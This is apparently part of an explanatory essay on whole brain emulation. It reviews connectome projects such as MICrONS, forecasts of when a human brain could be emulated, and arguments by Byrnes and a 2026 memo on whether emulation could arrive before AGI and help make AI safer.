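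Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed in *The digital sphinx* that a realistic video proves little about the brain model behind it. They connected a model of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The virtual body walked like a fly, even though worms have no legs. Brunton and colleagues argue that a randomly connected network would have worked just as well as the worm model, because all the learning took place in the translating network.

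Srinivas Turaga, one of the researchers behind the visual-system model, said in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that a random network might also make Eon's fly walk. Shiu conceded that it is "not a full blown copy of a fly". The criticism applies mainly to the walking. Feeding and grooming do rely on pathways in the connectome, but Shiu had already demonstrated those without a body. Evidence from inside the model would be more convincing. One test, raised in *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, a critique of the announcement, is whether the model reproduces the moving bump of activity that a real fly uses to track its heading.

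Better maps will remove some of these shortcuts. In June 2026, *Nature* published a connectome of the fly's entire nervous system. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* describes that system as a set of local circuits that coordinate behaviour together. Modellers could use the connectome to replace some of the artificial controllers with real wiring, but they would still have to estimate how the fly's neurons and muscles respond.

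### A brain with frozen weights

Suppose researchers solved all these problems and had a model of a mouse brain with every synapse set correctly for one moment. If the synapses never changed, the model would be like a neural network with frozen weights, which no longer learns. Real synapses can strengthen or weaken within a second of use. Other changes develop over minutes or hours, and over days neurons form new synapses and lose old ones. A frozen model might react normally to a sound or a moving object, but it could not learn its way through a maze. Its behaviour might stay plausible for only seconds or minutes before the missing changes began to matter, but nobody has a mammalian model good enough to test this.

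Connectomics is poorly suited to discovering the rules behind these changes because electron microscopy destroys the tissue, so it can't image the same synapse before and after learning. Ding and colleagues consider the like-to-like pattern consistent with a rule that strengthens connections between neurons that are active together, although the way axons grow during development could also produce some of it. Even if such a rule helped produce the pattern, we can't tell from it how much a synapse changes after a given burst of firing, or how sleep and hormones alter that change.

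The rules of plasticity, unlike the wiring, are probably much the same in every mouse, so researchers may only have to work them out once. They could do some of that work on neurons grown in a dish, which are easier to measure repeatedly, but rules found there may not hold in a behaving animal. Zanichelli and colleagues include plasticity in what an emulation must reproduce, but they say their survey offers "only a glimpse" of the subject, and it gives forecasters little basis for estimating how long it would take to work out the rules.

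## When do forecasters expect brain emulation, and would it come in time to matter for AI safety?

Most published forecasts put the first emulation of a human brain between the 2040s and the 2070s. All of them rest on guesses about how fast neuroscience will advance. MICrONS has had little influence on these forecasts. The two that later writers build on predate the project, and the newer ones mention it in passing or not at all.

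### Where "50% by 2064" comes from

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) wrote the roadmap *Whole Brain Emulation* after a workshop at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They estimated how much computing power an emulation would need at each level of biological detail, then extended the trend in computer prices to see when $1 million would buy it. If modelling the electrical behaviour of every part of every neuron was enough, that budget would buy a sufficiently powerful supercomputer in 2033, or enough ordinary computers in 2068. A budget of $1 billion would bring the first date forward by 11 years and the second by 19. They concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century, and emulation of simple mammals one to two decades earlier.

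These dates mostly predict when the hardware would be available, because Sandberg and Bostrom expected computing power and money for scanning to be the main constraints. They also saw no obstacle to attempting an invertebrate immediately, but work on the worm has since shown that there was one, and it wasn't a lack of computing power. Schons points out that a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, several times as many as the worm has.

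The figure of a 50 per cent chance by 2064 comes from Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014), which generated 100,000 random scenarios. In each one, emulation arrives when the last of three things is ready: affordable computing power, a scanner that can handle a human brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a running model. Serious work on scanning, for example, starts at a random point in the 30 years after 2014 and takes about ten years, give or take ten. Among the scenarios that succeed, a quarter do so before 2053, half before 2064 and three quarters before 2080. Only 2.4 per cent succeed before 2040.

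People who repeat the figure sometimes leave out the condition "if it ever arrives". In 20 per cent of the scenarios computers never become good enough, so the model's overall chance of emulation by 2064 is nearer 40 per cent. That estimate also assumes researchers can work out how to interpret the scan. Sandberg thinks progress on such an open-ended problem probably can't be estimated, and he describes the model's inputs as "the author's own guesses".

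The result also depends on the data used for computer prices. Earlier versions of the paper used a different dataset and gave 2059, with a 10 per cent chance before 2040. *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, a blog post about one of those versions, objected that Sandberg's curves forced the cost of computing to stop falling by about 2040. He later tried curves without a floor and reported no drastic change. A bigger problem today is that hardware arrived last in 56 per cent of his scenarios. If computing is no longer the main constraint, the date depends more on the neuroscience, which was always the least certain input.

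The model that produced the 2064 date contains no connectomics data, although some writers attribute the date to the success of connectomics. Sandberg published the model two years before MICrONS began. Its closest reference to connectomics is a footnote listing projects already under way, including EyeWire, from Sebastian Seung's laboratory.

### Forecasts made since the map

Schons gives the most specific recent forecast. He expects the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and the first human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Both depend on first emulating an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly or a larval zebrafish, which he thinks could happen in three to eight years. Costs could easily be ten times higher, and the mouse could take ten more years and the human 20 to 50 more, which would put human emulation as late as the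 late 2090s. He calls his budgets and timelines optimistic and gives error ranges only toward higher costs and later dates, so the late 2040s is better read as an early date than as a middle estimate.

Schons's estimate for a first human connectome is higher than his budget for the whole human emulation. He multiplies his price for a first mouse connectome by 1,000 and gets about $100 billion. That figure assumes today's prices for microscopes and storage, so the emulation budget is enough only if those prices fall several-fold. The multiplier of 1,000 may also be too low. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain but roughly 2,400 times the volume, and microscopes have to image all of that volume. Scaled by volume, even a $100 million mouse connectome would imply $240 billion for a human one.

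Schons's essay mentions MICrONS once, in a footnote, as a famous example of a project that mapped wiring and recorded activity in the same animal. His main example is a zebrafish project that recorded about 70,000 neurons in a single larva and then imaged its brain.

In May 2026 the Allen Institute, which helped to make the MICrONS map, wrote that human emulation was "likely a few decades away". The article reports on the survey that Schons led, and an Allen Institute researcher, Anton Arkhipov, is one of its authors, so this isn't a separate forecast. The article mentions MICrONS in one sentence, in a list of technical advances.

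Forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus are more independent, but they are limited evidence. In October 2025 the median answer to Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) was November 2073, with a range from 2042 to 2207. The site's forecasts for smaller targets are confusing. On Metaculus' *Will a exascale volume of connectome be mapped and revealed* (2021), forecasters gave a 58 per cent chance that this would happen by June 2031. If "exascale" means an exabyte of images, that is about as much data as a whole mouse brain would produce at MICrONS resolution. Forecasters also gave a 33 per cent chance that someone would upload the worm *C. elegans* before 2030, to the satisfaction of leading neuroscientists. Yet the median date for a worm model that reproduces all the animal's behaviour with 90 per cent accuracy was 2063, only ten years before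 the median date for human brain emulation. Just ten people had answered that last worm question, so the ten-year gap is weak evidence.

### The Blue Brain Project

In 2009 Henry Markram said that an artificial human brain could be ready within ten years. He had started the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne in 2005 to build detailed computer models of rodent brains and eventually a human one. By 2015 his team had published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons in roughly a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex. The project closed at the end of 2024 without producing a model of a whole human brain or an emulation of a mouse brain.

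Markram's team had no wiring map of the tissue it was modelling, so it predicted the connections from the shapes of sample cells and statistics about how such cells connect. MICrONS supplies some of the missing data, so it is reasonable to expect the next attempts to do better. But more computing power without better data has achieved little. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University used 14,000 graphics chips to run a model with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has. The neuron count overstates how close this came to emulating a human brain. According to Schons, the researchers estimated the wiring from an MRI scan about a million times too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron five to ten times too few synapses. The model ran at 1/120th of real speed and covered about five minutes of brain time.

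Schons's forecast is easier to check than Markram's because it has an early milestone. If nobody has a well-tested fly or fish emulation by about 2034, his dates for the mouse and the human should slip too.

### Could connectomics make AI safer?

Steven Byrnes, an AI-safety researcher who studies how the brain's design bears on AI, argued in 2023 that faster progress in connectomics would reduce the risk from advanced AI. In his account, the cortex and a few other regions run large learning algorithms, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain much of what he calls "innate drives". These drives make pain bad and food good, and he believes they also produce the social instincts behind human morality. If engineers copy the learning algorithms first, they could build very capable AI without knowing how to give it anything like compassion. He wants neuroscientists to understand the drives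 first, and complains that most of those with a talent for algorithms work on the cortex.

Byrnes thinks connectomics would help with the drives much more than with the learning algorithms. A wiring map of the cortex mostly records what an animal has learned, as a file of trained weights does for a neural network, and gives only indirect clues about how it learns. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of specialised circuits, so a map of them would reveal more about what they do.

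He also hopes that connectomics could bring emulation forward. Anyone who understood the brain well enough to emulate it could also build a brain-like AI from scratch, and would probably finish that first. But if complete human connectomes were already stored when that understanding arrived, the two might be finished at about the same time. With luck, effort and good secrecy, emulations might even exist for a year or two before other human-level AI. He finds this appealing because an emulation of a kind person should be kind, whereas a new AI's motives could be alien.

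MICrONS supports this case only indirectly, because it maps visual cortex. Byrnes himself counts the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex among the large body of cortical data that more connectomics would add little to. The map does show that it is possible to map mammalian tissue at this scale, and the same methods could be used lower in the brain. But he also wants to know which signalling molecules each neuron releases and detects, so electron microscopy alone would not be enough. Neither of the two NIH projects aiming for ten cubic millimetres is mapping the hypothalamus. And a mouse may be the wrong animal, because Byrnes suspects that human social drives differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees.

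MICrONS produced modest results for IARPA, which had hoped for the discovery that Byrnes would like to delay. This weakly supports his claim about learning algorithms, but it doesn't prove that the next programme will also fall short.

Byrnes's dates were the weakest part of his argument. He wrote that it was "not crazy to hope" for whole primate connectomes in the 2020s and human ones in the 2030s. A software engineer in a Princeton connectomics laboratory disagreed. After talking to colleagues, the engineer thought a whole mouse connectome might take about a decade, and called that somewhat optimistic. The engineer expected primate brains to take a few decades, because imaging methods don't yet scale and people still have to proofread the results. Byrnes answered that he had described a hope, not an expectation, and that protein barcodes might remove the need for proofreading. No whole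 mouse connectome had been finished by late 2026, so the engineer has been right so far about the 2020s.

Others think emulation research could do harm. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts that a finished human emulation would be very helpful, but argues that a project that solved between 5 and 95 per cent of the problem would mainly give AI developers useful ideas. That worry doesn't fit well with recent AI progress, which owes little to neuroscience. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo on whether to fund emulation for the sake of AI safety, estimates that spending $100 million on it would bring advanced AI forward by about a day. The estimate is very rough, but the true figure would have to be a hundred times larger for the harm to look serious.

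### AGI will probably come first

Byrnes expected large language models to stall before reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. He added that if they didn't stall, AGI would come so soon that no other research programme would matter. So the value of his plan depends heavily on when AGI arrives.

Recent forecasts of AGI are much earlier than any serious date for emulation. On 25 November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65 per cent chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, meaning a system that can do the kinds of thinking we expect of an ordinary person (Digg, *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*, November 2026). His fellow founder Demis Hassabis, who sets a higher bar for AGI, expects it within two to three years (The Free Press Journal,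 *"It's Soon"*, October 2026). Both men have led a company that is trying to build AGI, so they have a stake in these forecasts. But even if AGI came 15 years later than they expect, it would still arrive before Schons's early date for a human emulation.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviewed predictions as they stood early in the year. Prediction markets and models based on computing power centred on the 2030s, but one prominent forecast was close to the date when Schons hopes for a human emulation. The latest large survey of AI researchers had a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. However, the researchers answered in 2023, when the median was already 13 years earlier than in the previous survey, so they would probably give an earlier date now.

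Metaculus forecasters gave a 1 per cent chance that brain emulation will be the first route to human-level digital intelligence (*Will human brain emulation be the first successful route*, 2016). The 2026 memo reaches the same conclusion, and adds that even Schons's human emulation would probably be a generic brain that couldn't learn. People who want emulation for safety usually want something more demanding, such as copies of particular people they trust.

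Schons began his research hoping that emulation could help give AI human-like thought and values, but he now says he is "less certain about this assumption" because AI is advancing so fast. He puts more weight on medicine and on understanding the brain.

### How much could AI shorten the path?

Emulation could arrive earlier than all the dates above if AI takes over much of the research. Schons doubts that AI would help enough. He expects it to speed up some steps a great deal, but says the process has dozens of steps that must happen in order, many limited by chemistry or by skills that people learn over years in a laboratory. A new discovery could also add work, for instance if modelling a neuron turned out to require hundreds of molecular labels rather than a few.

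The memo asks how long human emulation would take if AGI arrived tomorrow and AI could do all the thinking. Proofreading, where PATHFINDER has already shown what software can do, would become nearly free. Three slow jobs would remain, mostly one after another:

- Working out the rules by which neurons respond and learn would take 3 to 12 months. Neurons grown in a dish need one to three months to mature, and researchers would want at least one batch to check the rules even if simulations replaced most experiments.
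- Testing the method on a mouse would take 2 to 4 months, assuming only one or two attempts.
- Scanning a human brain would take 2 to 4 months. Preparing the tissue takes several weeks however many machines are available.

These add up to between 7 and 20 months. The memo gives about six months as the very optimistic case and more than a year as the more likely one. Many of the estimates were made with the help of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and the memo describes them as rough.

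Expanding a brain and imaging it at the speed of today's best demonstration would take about 900,000 microscope-years. The memo reduces this to 16,000 by assuming that the same tissue preparation can be combined with a microscope that is 56 times faster but doesn't yet have the necessary resolution. A one-year scan would then need 16,000 microscopes, and a three-month scan about 64,000. The cost of learning the rules is even less certain. A million measurements on neurons in a dish might cost $100 million, and a hundred million might cost $5–10 billion, but nobody knows which number of measurements is closer to what an emulation needs.

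So chemistry and microscopy probably rule out an emulation within weeks of AGI, but they don't explain a delay of decades. Most of the time in Schons's forecast comes from failed attempts, missing knowledge and a shortage of money, and very capable AI could reduce all three. If Legg is right about 2027 and much stronger systems follow quickly, a human emulation is conceivable in the early or mid-2030s, years after AGI but well before Schons's date. Metaculus forecasters think rapid progress is far less likely than the memo suggests. In November 2025 they gave a 1 per cent chance that mind uploading will have happened by five years after AGI (will_aldred, 2024). They may think the science is harder than the memo implies, or that nobody would pay for an emulation by then.

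Emulations that arrived after AGI would also be poor substitutes for it. The memo estimates that each would need about 20,000 high-end AI chips and cost around $40,000 an hour, while running at no more than about five times human speed. Byrnes suggested, among other uses, letting emulated researchers spend subjective centuries thinking about how to make AI safe, but at five times human speed each century would take 20 years. An emulation might also be untrustworthy, since small errors in the learning rules could change its personality as much as long-term drug use changes a person's.

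That leaves the possibility that governments agree to halt AI development for long enough to build emulations. The memo gives a 10 per cent chance that emulations would be useful for safety, and a 10 per cent chance that such a halt would be politically possible if they would be. Both numbers are guesses, and a reader who thinks a halt is likely should value emulation more. But the memo also estimates that $100 million spent before AGI would bring the first human emulation forward by only about nine days, because AI would later redo most of the work much faster.
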